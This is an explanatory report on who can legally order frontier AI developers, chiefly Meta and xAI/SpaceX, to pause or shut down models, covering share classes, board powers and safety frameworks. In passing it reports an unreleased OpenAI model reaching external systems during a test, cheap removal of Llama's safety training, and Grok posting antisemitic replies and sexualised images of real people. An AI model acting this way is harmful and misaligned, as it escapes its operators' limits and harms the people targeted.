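# Ownership structure and who really holds shutdown authority over frontier AI

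## Who can order an AI company to stop: shares, directors and executives

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Each can in principle halt its own systems by abandoning a training run, holding back a release, or switching off a service that people already use. Stopping authority is the power to order such a halt and be obeyed. Within a company, it depends partly on technical staff and written safety rules, but ultimately on company law, because the people who give the order can lose their jobs for it. Executives answer to a board of directors, and in most companies the shareholders choose the board. Whoever holds the voting shares can therefore influence, and sometimes decide, whether a company stops a dangerous system.

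### What a stop order can target

An AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training produces this file over weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. The company can then let its staff use the model, release it to customers, and keep it running as a service. Someone can order an intervention at any of these stages. A pause halts training or release for a time, a restriction limits who may use a system or for what, and decommissioning withdraws it permanently.

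Stopping a training run is expensive but easy to undo, because engineers can resume from the last saved copy of the model. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). An unreleased model had reached external systems during an internal cybersecurity test.

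That incident happened before any release, so stopping a release is not enough, and there must also be a way to stop use inside the company. Developers' written rules are less strict about internal use than about release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before the company deploys a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability. It requires safeguards during development as well only if the model reaches the next level, "Critical". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document written to meet Californian and European rules, also separates approval for continued development and internal use from approval for deployment.

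Holding back a release disrupts almost nobody, because no customer depends on the model yet. Switching off a running service is also reversible, but it immediately disables the products customers have built on it and doesn't undo any harm the model has already caused.

If a company deletes every copy of a model's weights, it can get the model back only by training it again. If the company keeps a copy, or a thief has one, someone can run the model again. Neither of the two OpenAI documents sets out a procedure for deleting or recalling weights. A developer that publishes open weights cannot undo the release. Strangers can then run the model on their own machines and the developer cannot order them to stop, so its last chance to stop the model is before release.

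### From the safety team to the shareholders

If a developer's safety staff conclude that a finished model is too dangerous to release, they can usually only advise against releasing it. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends safeguards. The company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

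Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, the chief executive and a staff member designated as the Responsible Scaling Officer make the "ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the development or deployment plans that follow from it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake that elects most of the directors. The board and the trust must both explicitly approve if the argument for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, meaning that the company's own models add little to the danger that other developers' models pose anyway.

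A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules on which dangerous capabilities call for which safeguards, and who decides. It binds a company only until the company rewrites it, so the power to amend the rules matters as much as the rules themselves. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, recounts that the first version of Anthropic's framework committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The version of February 2026 replaced that commitment. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others pressed on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now promises to delay in narrower circumstances, for instance when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model of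 its own, and says it would strongly consider pausing in others. The change went through the company's own channels, in which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments and the board approves them after consulting the trust.

The board has authority over the executives. Anthropic and many other large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the board manages the business or directs those who do, under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter. The State of Delaware's plain-language guide, *The Delaware Way*, explains that the board's ordinary powers include hiring and firing executives. A board can therefore forbid a release the chief executive wants, or order one the chief executive has refused, and dismiss an executive who will not comply. It can also give some of its powers to a committee of directors.

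Shareholders normally influence a company through its board rather than by giving operating orders. The holders of a majority of the votes can remove any or all of the directors, with or without cause, and the threat of removal may be enough to make directors comply. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how, in a typical start-up, venture capital firms take board seats along with their shares and often hold most of the votes between them. Through the board, they influence who runs the company and whether to sell it.

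Delaware law allows several departures from this pattern, and the AI companies' more unusual arrangements depend on them:

- A company may divide its directors into as many as three classes, with one class up for election each year. Unless the company's charter provides otherwise, shareholders can then remove directors early only for cause, so a new majority owner may have to wait through two annual meetings to replace most of the board.
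- The charter may let one class of stock elect particular directors. Only the holders of that class can then remove those directors without cause.
- The charter may give some directors more votes than others, or assign the board's powers to other people altogether.

The second and third of these allow for mission guardians, people whom investors do not choose and who have the power to put a company's mission ahead of investors' returns. The security of their position depends on who can amend the charter.

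The right to give an order does not ensure that the order will hold. Engineers have to carry it out, enough staff have to stay for the company to function, and the firms that supply money and computing power have to cooperate. OpenAI's board had the formal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so in November 2023. Fan and Nguyen recount that nearly 670 of some 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. It may also be impossible to shut a model down reliably, a danger that OpenAI's governance framework includes under "loss of control".

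### Dual-class shares

An ordinary share carries one vote and economic rights, meaning a proportional claim on dividends and on the company's value. Dual-class companies issue two or more kinds of stock with different numbers of votes per share, so a founder can sell most of the company and keep most of the votes.

The arithmetic is short. Let a founder hold a fraction *x* of all the shares, each with *k* votes, while everyone else's shares carry one vote. The founder's votes are then in proportion to *kx* and everyone else's to 1 − *x*. The founder has a majority when *kx* > 1 − *x*, which rearranges to

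*x* > 1/(*k* + 1).

With ten votes a share the threshold is 1/11, or about 9.1% of the company.

Suppose a company has 1 billion shares. The founder owns 100 million of them, with ten votes each, and other holders own the rest, with one vote each. The founder has 1 billion of the 1.9 billion votes, or 52.6%, and can elect every director that the shareholders vote on together while owning only a tenth of the company. If the founder sells 10 million shares and these convert to one-vote stock, the founder has 900 million votes against the other holders' 910 million, and loses the majority with 49.7%.

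The common ratio is ten to one. Renaissance Capital, which researches share offerings, puts the more extreme cases at twenty to one and names a few companies that went further. The software firms C3.ai and Expensify gave certain insiders 50 votes a share, and the energy company TerraForm Global gave one class of stock 100. The table shows how large a stake a founder needs at each ratio. The last column is included because a holder with only a third of the votes can count as controlling under Delaware law, if the holder also has authority over management and the two together give the holder as much power as a majority owner would have.

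| Votes per founder share | Stake above which the founder has a majority of votes | Stake that gives one third of votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 33.3% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 4.8% |
| 20 | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.5% |

In 2017, the social media company Snap sold non-voting shares to the public, so outside buyers could not outvote the insiders however many shares they bought. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters and no economic rights.

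Such structures used to be rare among technology companies. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, has counted them among American initial public offerings (IPOs, a company's first sale of shares to the public) back to 1980. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public (48%) had more than one class of shares (Ritter, 2026, *Initial Public Offerings*). Across all industries, 37 of 90 did (41%), compared with about 10% for the whole period from 1980 to 2025. The jump among technology companies came in 2015, when the figure went from 3 of 53 the year before to 14 of 38. The count includes any company with two or more classes of shares, whatever the voting ratio and whoever holds them, so it overstates how many have a founder with an outright majority of votes.

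Dual-class shares have not obviously hurt investors. Ritter found that dual-class technology companies that went public between 1980 and 2024 beat listed firms of similar size and valuation by about 19 percentage points over three years, while single-class technology companies trailed by about 2 points. Outside technology, dual-class companies trailed by 12 points. These averages of past returns don't show how a company with one dominant voter would handle a rare and very large danger. A founder with a majority of the votes can order a costly pause even if other investors object, but can also replace a board that wants one.

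Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange classify a company as controlled if one person, group or other company holds more than half of the votes for directors. A controlled company does not have to have a majority of independent directors or leave executive pay and board nominations to independent directors, but it must still have an independent audit committee. It may choose to keep an independent board, but those directors owe their seats to the controlling shareholder, whom they might have to overrule.

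### What directors and controlling owners owe

Directors of a Delaware company have two main duties, loyalty and care. Loyalty means acting in good faith for the company and its shareholders rather than for themselves, and care means informing themselves properly before deciding. If directors meet both duties, the courts apply the business judgment rule and will not second-guess their decision, even if it turns out badly. But loyalty does not allow a director to cause the company to break the law to make a profit, as the State of Delaware notes. A legal order to stop an AI system therefore binds the board whatever the shareholders would prefer.

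A controlling shareholder, someone with enough votes to decide who sits on the board, also has duties, but they mostly concern self-dealing. They cover transactions between the company and its controller, and those that give the controller a benefit other shareholders do not get. Since a 2025 amendment to Delaware law, such a deal cannot be challenged as a breach of duty if it is properly approved by a committee of disinterested directors or by the disinterested shareholders, or if it is fair. A deal that takes the company private needs both approvals unless it is fair. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld these protections in February 2026 (Debevoise, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor*, 2026).

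These rules are not designed to prevent recklessness. If a controlling owner pressed the board to release a model over the safety team's objections, the expected profit would ordinarily go to all shareholders alike, so the decision would not count as a controlling-shareholder transaction. Under the Delaware Code, controllers acting in that capacity also do not owe damages for carelessness, only for disloyalty, bad faith, knowing illegality or an improper personal benefit.

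When directors want to stop but shareholders would lose money by it, the standard authority is a case about Craigslist, the classified-advertising website. Its founder, Craig Newmark, and its chief executive, James Buckmaster, together owned about 72% and ran it largely as a community service, charging only for some job and apartment listings. eBay owned the other 28.4%. After eBay launched a competing site in 2007, the two men used their control of the board to adopt a rights plan, which restricted eBay from buying more shares and made its existing stake harder to sell. They also issued new shares that diluted eBay to 24.9%, and staggered the election of directors so that eBay could no longer be sure of a seat. They defended the rights plan as a way to protect Craigslist's public-service culture from a future owner.

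Chandler (2010), in *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster*, cancelled the rights plan and the share issue but upheld the staggered board. The judge reasoned that the two directors had to promote the company's value for its shareholders because they had chosen a for-profit form and accepted millions of dollars from eBay.

The ruling is narrower than people often suggest when they cite it as requiring companies to maximize profit. eBay had challenged the three defensive measures, and the ruling did not require Craigslist to raise its fees. Chandler also accepted that in ordinary business decisions courts do not question a rational judgment that charity, higher wages or a particular culture will eventually benefit shareholders. He applied a stricter test to the rights plan because it was a defensive measure, and the two men made no serious attempt to show that their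 culture increased profits.

An AI company's board could pass the ordinary test fairly easily, because a dangerous model can bring lawsuits, new regulation and the loss of customers, and a delay to avoid them is a business judgment. The test becomes harder to pass if directors admit that a stop will cost shareholders heavily and never benefit them, and that they intend to order it anyway for the sake of humanity. An outside shareholder could then sue, as eBay did. A controlling shareholder who opposed the stop would hardly need to sue, since replacing the directors is quicker.

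### What public benefit status changes

The public benefit corporation, or PBC, exists partly to remove that difficulty. It is a for-profit company whose charter names one or more public benefits. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated benefit. Anthropic is a PBC whose stated purpose is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ...", as quoted in a July 2025 comparison of developers by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI. The same comparison lists Google and Meta as ordinary for-profit companies.

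Public benefit corporation status helps a board that wants to stop a system. Directors can give up profit openly, and the law treats them as having done their duty so long as the decision is informed, disinterested and one that some person of sound judgment would approve. The same standard also protects a board that goes ahead with the system, because balancing profit against other interests can justify either choice. A court would intervene only if it found the choice close to indefensible.

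Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and the directors owe no duty to the public or to anyone else the company's conduct affects. Together the plaintiffs must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. In a listed company worth $1 trillion, 2% would be $20 billion, so the $2 million rule allows a moderately wealthy investor to sue. A user whom the model has harmed, or a safety researcher, cannot bring such a suit without owning stock. Even if a suit succeeds, the directors may owe no damages. Without a conflict of interest, a failure to balance does not by itself count as disloyalty or bad faith unless the charter provides otherwise, and companies may shield directors from damages for lesser faults.

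Some states give public officials a larger role. According to the Future of Life Institute, Nevada, where xAI had registered as a benefit corporation, lets its attorney general sue a company that departs from its public purpose, but Delaware does not.

A Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) is still subject to the rest of the state's company law, which lets holders of a majority of the votes remove the directors. The board may legally put safety first, but shareholders can elect a different board unless the charter gives someone else the power to choose directors.

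## Meta: a founder with most of the votes

Meta is the clearest case of founder control among the frontier developers. Mark Zuckerberg, its founder, is chief executive and chair of the board, and he holds most of the shareholder votes. He can order an AI system shut down, and nobody else at Meta can keep one shut down if he objects.

### Zuckerberg's votes and the new non-voting shares

Meta's Class A shares carry one vote each and trade on Nasdaq. Its Class B shares carry ten votes each and convert to Class A if Zuckerberg sells them. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) reports that he controlled 341.8 million of the 342.4 million Class B shares on 1 April 2026. This gave him 60.8% of the votes with about 13.5% of all the shares. Gerut (2026) reported in *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* that the figures were 60.6% and 13.4% by October.

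Zuckerberg's voting power has grown from 53.7% in 2013 because Meta spent years buying back Class A shares. It stopped the buybacks as the cost of its AI data centres rose, and in late 2025 it decided that it needed outside capital. Selling more Class A stock would dilute his votes, but Gerut found in a company filing that Meta could have raised about $700 billion in equity before he lost his majority.

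In October 2026 Meta nevertheless announced a third class of stock, Class C, with no votes. Every shareholder is due to receive one Class C share for each share they hold when the plan takes effect on 19 January 2027. Days later, Meta announced a share sale of up to $95 billion, including about $60 billion of non-voting stock, according to *Meta announces $95B offering to fund AI* (Hoffman, 2026). *Meta Launches $35 Billion Stock Offerings, Outlines Up to $60 Billion More* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Meta had not agreed terms for the non-voting part and did not expect to begin selling it before 2027. The remaining $35 billion or so consisted of $22.5 billion of Class A stock, which Meta offered through forward sale agreements, and preferred stock that must later convert into common stock.

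The raise barely reduces Zuckerberg's control. At a market value of about $1.5 trillion, $35 billion is about 59 million shares. Even if all of them became one-vote stock, his share of the votes would fall from 60.6% to about 60%, and his share of the company from 13.4% to about 13.1%. The Class C sales would reduce only his share of the company.

Zuckerberg can also sell a fifth of his own Class C shares immediately. If they carry the same economic rights as the older stock, selling that fifth would cut his stake in the company to about 12% without reducing his votes. He can sell the other four-fifths only if he sells or converts an equal number of voting shares.

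### What Meta's directors can do

Meta's executives serve at the board's discretion, so the directors could legally forbid a release or dismiss Zuckerberg as chief executive. But all twelve directors stand for election every year, and he has enough votes to choose every one of them. Meta's *Information Statement* (2026) records that seven of his holding companies, with 56.1% of the votes, approved the Class C plan by written consent on 20 October. Meta held no meeting, and the plan needed no other shareholder's approval. He could presumably replace a director the same way.

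Although Nasdaq classifies Meta as a controlled company, every director except Zuckerberg is independent by the exchange's definition. The lead independent director, Robert Kimmitt, can call board meetings and convene the independent directors without management. An independent committee has the sole power to recommend the board's nominees. Its chair, Peggy Alford, was once chief financial officer of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, Zuckerberg and his wife's philanthropic organisation, but the board judged her independent.

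The audit and privacy committee is mainly responsible for overseeing AI, and its duties include compliance in generative AI. Meta set up a risk and strategy committee in June 2025 to advise the board on balancing growth against risk, and it met twice that year. The responsibilities Meta lists for the two committees do not include approving or vetoing the release of a model.

The negotiations over Class C shares give some idea of how hard the independent directors can push. In August, Zuckerberg asked for 20 new shares for every existing one, plus a pay package. A special committee of three directors called this "excessive" and at one point discussed resigning. The final plan gave one new share for each existing one, which still provided Zuckerberg with stock he could sell without losing votes.

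*Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan* (Dina, 2026) reports that two pension and benefit funds and two individual investors sued on 27 October to block the plan. The plaintiffs allege that Zuckerberg "bullied" the committee by threatening to block any new voting shares and to leave California, where voters were about to decide on a wealth tax. They also say that the three directors lacked independence from him. If that is true, the deal could lose its protection under Delaware law. No court had tested these claims when the plaintiffs filed suit.

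Such suits are the strongest tool Meta's other shareholders have. In November 2025, Zuckerberg and other directors agreed to a $190 million settlement with shareholders who accused the board of failing to oversee the company's handling of personal data. But these suits come after the harm, and a settlement leaves Zuckerberg in control.

Even if Zuckerberg lost his majority, he would be hard to remove quickly. Under Meta's charter, if Class B shares ever fall below half of the votes, the board will switch to staggered three-year terms, which would slow any attempt to replace it.

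### How the other shareholders vote

All ten shareholder proposals failed at the annual meeting on 27 May 2026. The totals in Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) do not separate Zuckerberg's votes from everyone else's. In *Meta AGM Results*, a corporate-governance blogger who writes as Mr. CorpGov estimated how the other shareholders voted by subtracting Zuckerberg's 3.42 billion votes from those cast against each proposal. The estimate assumes that Zuckerberg voted every share as the board recommended.

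| Proposal | Support among all votes | Estimated support without Zuckerberg |
|---|---|---|
| One vote for every share | 26.5% | 85.2% |
| Publish results by share class | 20.1% | 64.7% |
| Report on oversight of data used for AI | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Data protection assessment of AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Report on tying executive pay to child safety | 3.4% | 11.1% |

Zuckerberg therefore almost certainly outvoted a large majority of the other shareholders on the proposal for equal voting rights. The nonbinding proposal asked the board to phase out the extra votes within about seven years. The board replied that the existing structure lets directors and managers focus on the long term.

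The AI proposals, by contrast, would have failed even without Zuckerberg's votes. Two-thirds of the other votes opposed the proposed report on AI data, and almost four-fifths opposed the chatbot assessment. Neither proposal would have stopped a system, and an investor might worry about AI and still think another report useless. Even so, these votes give little reason to expect Meta's other shareholders to demand more caution if they had control.

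The election of directors shows Zuckerberg's power more directly. John Elkann, a director who had attended about 70% of his meetings in 2025, kept his seat with 82.7% of all votes but only an estimated 44.6% of the votes Zuckerberg did not hold.

### Who decides to hold back a model

Meta published its safety framework, the *Frontier AI Framework*, in February 2025. That version covers catastrophes that someone might cause through cyberattacks or through chemical and biological weapons, and it ties Meta's response to how much a model would contribute:

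- If a model would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of these catastrophes, and Meta cannot reduce the risk, the company stops development and restricts access to a small number of experts.
- If a model would help significantly but would not be enough to make the catastrophe possible, Meta does not release it and works on safeguards until the risk falls.
- If a model would give no significant help, Meta may release it.

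The word "uniquely" narrows the first rule. A dangerous model does not have to trigger a halt if attackers could get the same help elsewhere, so the commitment weakens as competitors' models improve.

Experts inside and outside Meta contribute to the assessment, and senior leaders at the company then decide whether to approve the model, ask for more testing or require more safeguards. These leaders work for Zuckerberg, who can order a halt they did not recommend or replace them if they insist on one he rejects. Meta can also rewrite the framework.

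### The chatbot filings in New Mexico

Court documents give a rare view of Zuckerberg's part in a decision about restricting AI, though the decision concerned a consumer product and not a catastrophic risk. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta over the sexual exploitation of children on its platforms. In January 2026 Reuters reported on internal Meta messages that the state had filed in the case. Meta's safety staff had warned in early 2024 about chatbot companions that could hold romantic or sexual conversations, including with minors.

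The state alleged that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", rejected the staff's recommendations. According to a filed summary of a February 2024 meeting, he wanted the rules to be less restrictive than staff had proposed. The next month, an employee wrote in a message that the team had pushed for parental controls that could turn the chatbots off, but that the AI product's managers had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg.

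Meta replied that the attorney general had picked documents selectively to give an inaccurate picture. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, pointed out that the same meeting summary showed that Zuckerberg wanted to block explicit conversations for younger teenagers and to stop adults from using under-age characters for romance. The messages are also second-hand accounts of what employees understood Zuckerberg to have decided.

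In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had violated New Mexico's consumer protection law in its treatment of young users and set penalties of $375 million. The verdict did not establish who had set the chatbot rules. If the state's account is right, though, the safety staff could only recommend a restriction, and the controlling owner turned it down. Meta had already announced in January 2026, shortly before the trial, that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a version with parental controls.

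### Open weights and the loss of stopping authority

Meta could suspend the characters because they ran on its own servers. But for years it published the weights of its main models, the Llama series, for anyone to download, and it has no comparable power over the downloaded copies. Meta can remove the weights from its website, but other people can keep sharing them.

In February 2023 Meta offered the first Llama model only to approved researchers, but about a week later someone posted the weights on a public forum. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but it could not retrieve the ones people had already saved.

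Users can also remove the safeguards inside an open model by retraining it. Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023), in *BadLlama*, removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200 while keeping its general abilities. A licence can forbid a use, but to enforce it the developer has to discover the violation and find a court that will act. Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported for Reuters, in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama*, that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted a Llama model for military intelligence. Meta's licence prohibited military use, and the company called the work unauthorised.

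Open weights let outside researchers study the models closely, and users do not have to depend on one company's goodwill. They also limit what a controlling owner can do, since Zuckerberg cannot withdraw a published model from people who rely on it. But this makes the decision to publish irreversible, and Zuckerberg can make it against everyone else's advice.

Meta's policy has since become more cautious. Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026 Meta released a new model, Muse Spark, through its own products and kept the weights private, though it said it hoped to open later versions. This lets Meta restrict or withdraw Muse Spark, which it can no longer do with the earlier Llama models.

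### Does founder control become harder to justify?

In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel accept that founder control may be good for a young company but argue that the case for it weakens with time. The founder's special talent may fade or no longer suit the business, while the extra votes keep other shareholders from choosing someone better. Founders also tend to sell shares over the years, so they bear less of the cost of their own mistakes.

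They add that a founder may keep control even when giving it up would make the company more valuable. Suppose the founder owns a fraction *a* of the company, that ending the extra votes would raise its value by *V*, and that control is worth *B* to the founder personally. The founder gains *aV* by giving up control and loses *B*, and so will keep it whenever

*B* > *aV*.

Zuckerberg owns 13.4% of Meta, so he would receive $1.34 billion from a change that raised the company's value by $10 billion. If he values control at more than that, he does better by refusing the change. The Class C plan makes refusal easier because it lets him reduce his stake, *a*, without giving up votes.

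The same split of losses can also make caution easier. If a pause cost Meta's shareholders $10 billion, Zuckerberg would bear $1.34 billion of it, and the rest would fall on shareholders who cannot remove him. An owner who cared enough about safety could therefore use his control to pursue it, largely at their expense. Defenders of founder control make a similar argument about business strategy. *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani, 2016) argues that a founder may see value in a plan that investors cannot yet recognise, and needs secure control to carry it out before they lose patience.

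Zuckerberg has been willing to spend against investors' wishes. Reality Labs, Meta's virtual-reality and wearables division, accounted for 18% of the company's costs in 2025, or about $21 billion. In October 2025, alarm over AI spending contributed to a $214 billion fall in Meta's market value, according to the investor that proposed equal voting rights. Meta now plans capital spending of $135–140 billion for 2026. Zuckerberg's votes would also let him maintain a long safety pause over investors' objections, but so far he has mostly used this freedom to build faster.

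Research on dual-class companies deals mainly with financial outcomes. In *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies*, Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009) compared American firms by the gap between insiders' votes and their economic stake. Where the gap was wider, chief executives earned more, acquisitions destroyed shareholder value more often, and capital spending added less to it. These are signs of weaker accountability to investors, which does not necessarily mean more harm to the public.

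Studies of pollution bear more directly on public harm, and their findings are more favourable to concentrated control. Berrone, Cruz and colleagues (2010), in *Socioemotional Wealth and Corporate Responses to Institutional Pressures*, compared the reported toxic emissions of 194 listed American firms from 1998 to 2002. Family-controlled firms had a better environmental record than the others, especially where their operations were concentrated in one area. The researchers suggest that this is because families care about their standing among their neighbours. Shive and Forster (2020), in *Corporate Governance and Pollution Externalities of Public and Private Firms*, likewise found that independent private companies polluted less and incurred fewer environmental penalties than comparable listed ones. Private companies owned by investment funds did no better than listed ones, so the advantage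 may depend on who the owner is.

Neither pollution study isolates the effect of extra votes per share, and firms with different owners may differ in other ways the researchers could not measure. Pollution is also a poor stand-in for a dangerous AI model. It recurs every year, regulators measure it, and a local owner may have to live with it. A founder with a frontier model may face a single decision about a harm that has never occurred, with most of the potential victims far away.

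## xAI and SpaceX: one person as controlling owner and chief executive

xAI develops Grok, a chatbot that people use through its own app or on the social network X. Elon Musk founded the company in 2023, and it now belongs to SpaceX, his rocket and satellite business. Musk is SpaceX's chief executive, chairman and controlling shareholder. His position is even more secure than Mark Zuckerberg's at Meta, because SpaceX's directors do not have the legal power to dismiss him.

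### From benefit corporation to part of SpaceX

xAI began as a for-profit benefit corporation in Nevada, committed to a "material positive impact on society and the environment". Nevada law required it to have an outsider assess its compliance each year and to publish a report on its public impact, according to The Decoder. It gave up that status in May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI over its turn towards profit. CNBC later found the change in state records, as MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* recounts. The change freed xAI from those duties, though they had never given anyone the power to stop a model.

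xAI bought X in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a preliminary prospectus from early June, treats both deals as transactions between companies under common control. Musk was effectively on both sides each time.

### Musk's votes and stake

SpaceX went public in June 2026 with two classes of stock. The public bought Class A shares, which carry one vote each, while Class B shares carry ten. The prospectus put Musk's voting power after the sale at 82.3% if the banks handling it used their full option on extra shares, which they had done when the sale closed on 15 June. The share counts in the prospectus imply that he holds about 46% of the company, though this may include stock awards he has not yet earned.

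Class B holders also vote separately to elect 51% of the directors, rounded up. Musk owns 91.6% of Class B, so this right would let him keep control with a very small stake. Class B shares generally convert to Class A when their holder sells them, so the class shrinks as Musk sells. If the other holders keep all of their roughly 477 million Class B shares, Musk needs only slightly more than that to outvote them, which is about 3.6% of SpaceX.

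Musk would lose his majority of all the votes sooner. If he sold his Class A shares first, this would happen when his stake fell to about 12%. Other shareholders could then outvote him on the remaining directors, but he would still choose most of the board. He has agreed not to sell any shares for 366 days after the offering.

In *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance*, Bebchuk and Kastiel (2026) apply to SpaceX their earlier argument that founder control becomes harder to justify with time. They point out that Musk could sell most of his stake without weakening his control, and would then bear little of the cost of his own mistakes. If he died or became incapacitated, control would presumably pass to his heirs or to the managers of his trusts. The prospectus does not name them, so an investor who trusts Musk's judgment about AI cannot know whose judgment might replace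 it.

### Who can remove him, and who can sue

Under SpaceX's charter, only a majority of the Class B shares can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director. Before the offering, Levine, DiNapoli and Frost wrote in *Letter to SpaceX re*, on behalf of large public pension funds, that he was "unfireable without his own consent". The Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control* quotes Bebchuk as calling the clause "not common", since boards usually keep the formal power to dismiss a chief executive.

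The directors could presumably still vote to hold back a Grok model. If Musk ignored the vote, they could not fire him, and he could remove most of them.

SpaceX is a Texas corporation, and its bylaws use recent Texas laws that make it harder for shareholders to challenge management:

- To sue on the company's behalf, shareholders must together own 3% of its stock, worth about $53 billion at the offering price. Delaware sets no minimum for ordinary suits of this kind. A federal court has upheld a similar threshold at another Texas company.
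- They must then prove that a director or officer breached a duty through fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers. Releasing a dangerous model through carelessness would not be enough.
- Disputes go to the Texas Business Court, or to arbitration if another court refuses to send them there. Shareholders give up jury trials and class actions.
- To put a proposal to a vote, investors must have held 3% of the voting shares for six months and must canvass the holders of 67% of the votes.

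The last rule would block nearly all proposals like those on AI at Meta's 2026 meeting, which small shareholders can file. SpaceX warns in the prospectus that Musk's control "will limit or preclude" other shareholders' influence over corporate matters and the election of directors. It also says it depends heavily on Musk, who does not work there full time.

### The board's role in AI safety

The prospectus lists eight directors, five of them independent by Nasdaq's definition. Days after the offering, SpaceX added the venture capitalist Roelof Botha as a ninth director, also independent. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Picks Sequoia’s Roelof Botha to Board Days After IPO* (2026) notes that he was chief financial officer of PayPal when Musk ran it. Ira Ehrenpreis, who chairs the board's committee on pay and nominations, is also a director of Tesla, Musk's car company. Either man might still confront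 Musk, but these ties give little reason to expect it.

No board committee has stated authority over AI safety. The audit committee oversees the accounts and legal compliance, which now covers some AI laws. The other committee handles pay and recommends directors. The full board oversees major risks, management assesses and handles them day to day, and Musk leads both. The board has the power to create an AI safety committee, but the prospectus mentions no plan to do so.

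xAI's safety framework, the *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, does provide for a shutdown. If xAI determined that keeping a system running would materially and unjustifiably raise the chance of a catastrophe, it would shut the system down temporarily and fully until it had a more targeted response. If users were exploiting a system to cause such a catastrophe, it would cut off their accounts and notify the authorities.

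The framework also sets numerical limits for some risks: Grok should answer fewer than one in twenty prohibited requests about biological and chemical weapons, and it should lie less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure. These limits give outsiders something to check, but xAI itself decides whether Grok meets them, and the framework gives no named officer or committee the power to overrule the chief executive. The framework also deals mainly with catastrophic risks. The two most visible episodes in which xAI restricted Grok did not come close to that threshold, so they show how the company handles public harm but do not test its emergency plan.

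### July 2025: antisemitic posts

On 8 July 2025 Grok's account on X posted a series of antisemitic replies to users. It praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

xAI gave its explanation four days later, along with an apology. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, a software update had mistakenly restored old instructions to the account. They told Grok not to worry about offending people and to match the tone of the posts it was answering, and it began to repeat users' extremist views. xAI said that the fault did not lie in the underlying model. Musk's own explanation was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

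xAI switched off the account's replies at about 3.13 p.m. on 8 July, some 16 hours after the update. In a statement posted from Grok's account that day, the company said it was deleting the posts and had acted to block hate speech before Grok published it. It also removed a line from Grok's published instructions that had encouraged politically incorrect claims.

No regulator had ordered any of this. xAI had already suspended the replies when, on 9 July, a Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts for insulting President Erdoğan and others, and Poland's digital minister said he would report Grok to the European Commission.

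The restriction was brief, and people could still talk to Grok privately in its app. On the evening of 9 July, xAI launched a new model, Grok 4. When asked its surname, Grok 4 sometimes searched the web, found jokes about the scandal and answered "Hitler". When asked for its opinion on a topic, it sometimes looked up what Musk had said. Within days xAI had to correct this model too, changing its instructions to stop both behaviours.

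### January 2026: sexualised images of real people

The second restriction took more than two weeks. In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to alter photographs of real people, and Grok posted the results in public replies. Satter, Wang and Dastin, reporting for Reuters, describe images of women and sometimes minors in revealing bikinis or underwear, or in degrading poses. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated the number of sexualised images at about 3 million, extrapolating from a sample covering 11 days.

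On 9 January X limited Grok's image tools on its social network to paying subscribers, but the separate Grok app still offered them to everyone. Indonesia blocked Grok the next day and Malaysia the day after. On 12 January Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation under a law that lets it impose large fines and ask a court to block a service. American lawmakers had also asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores.

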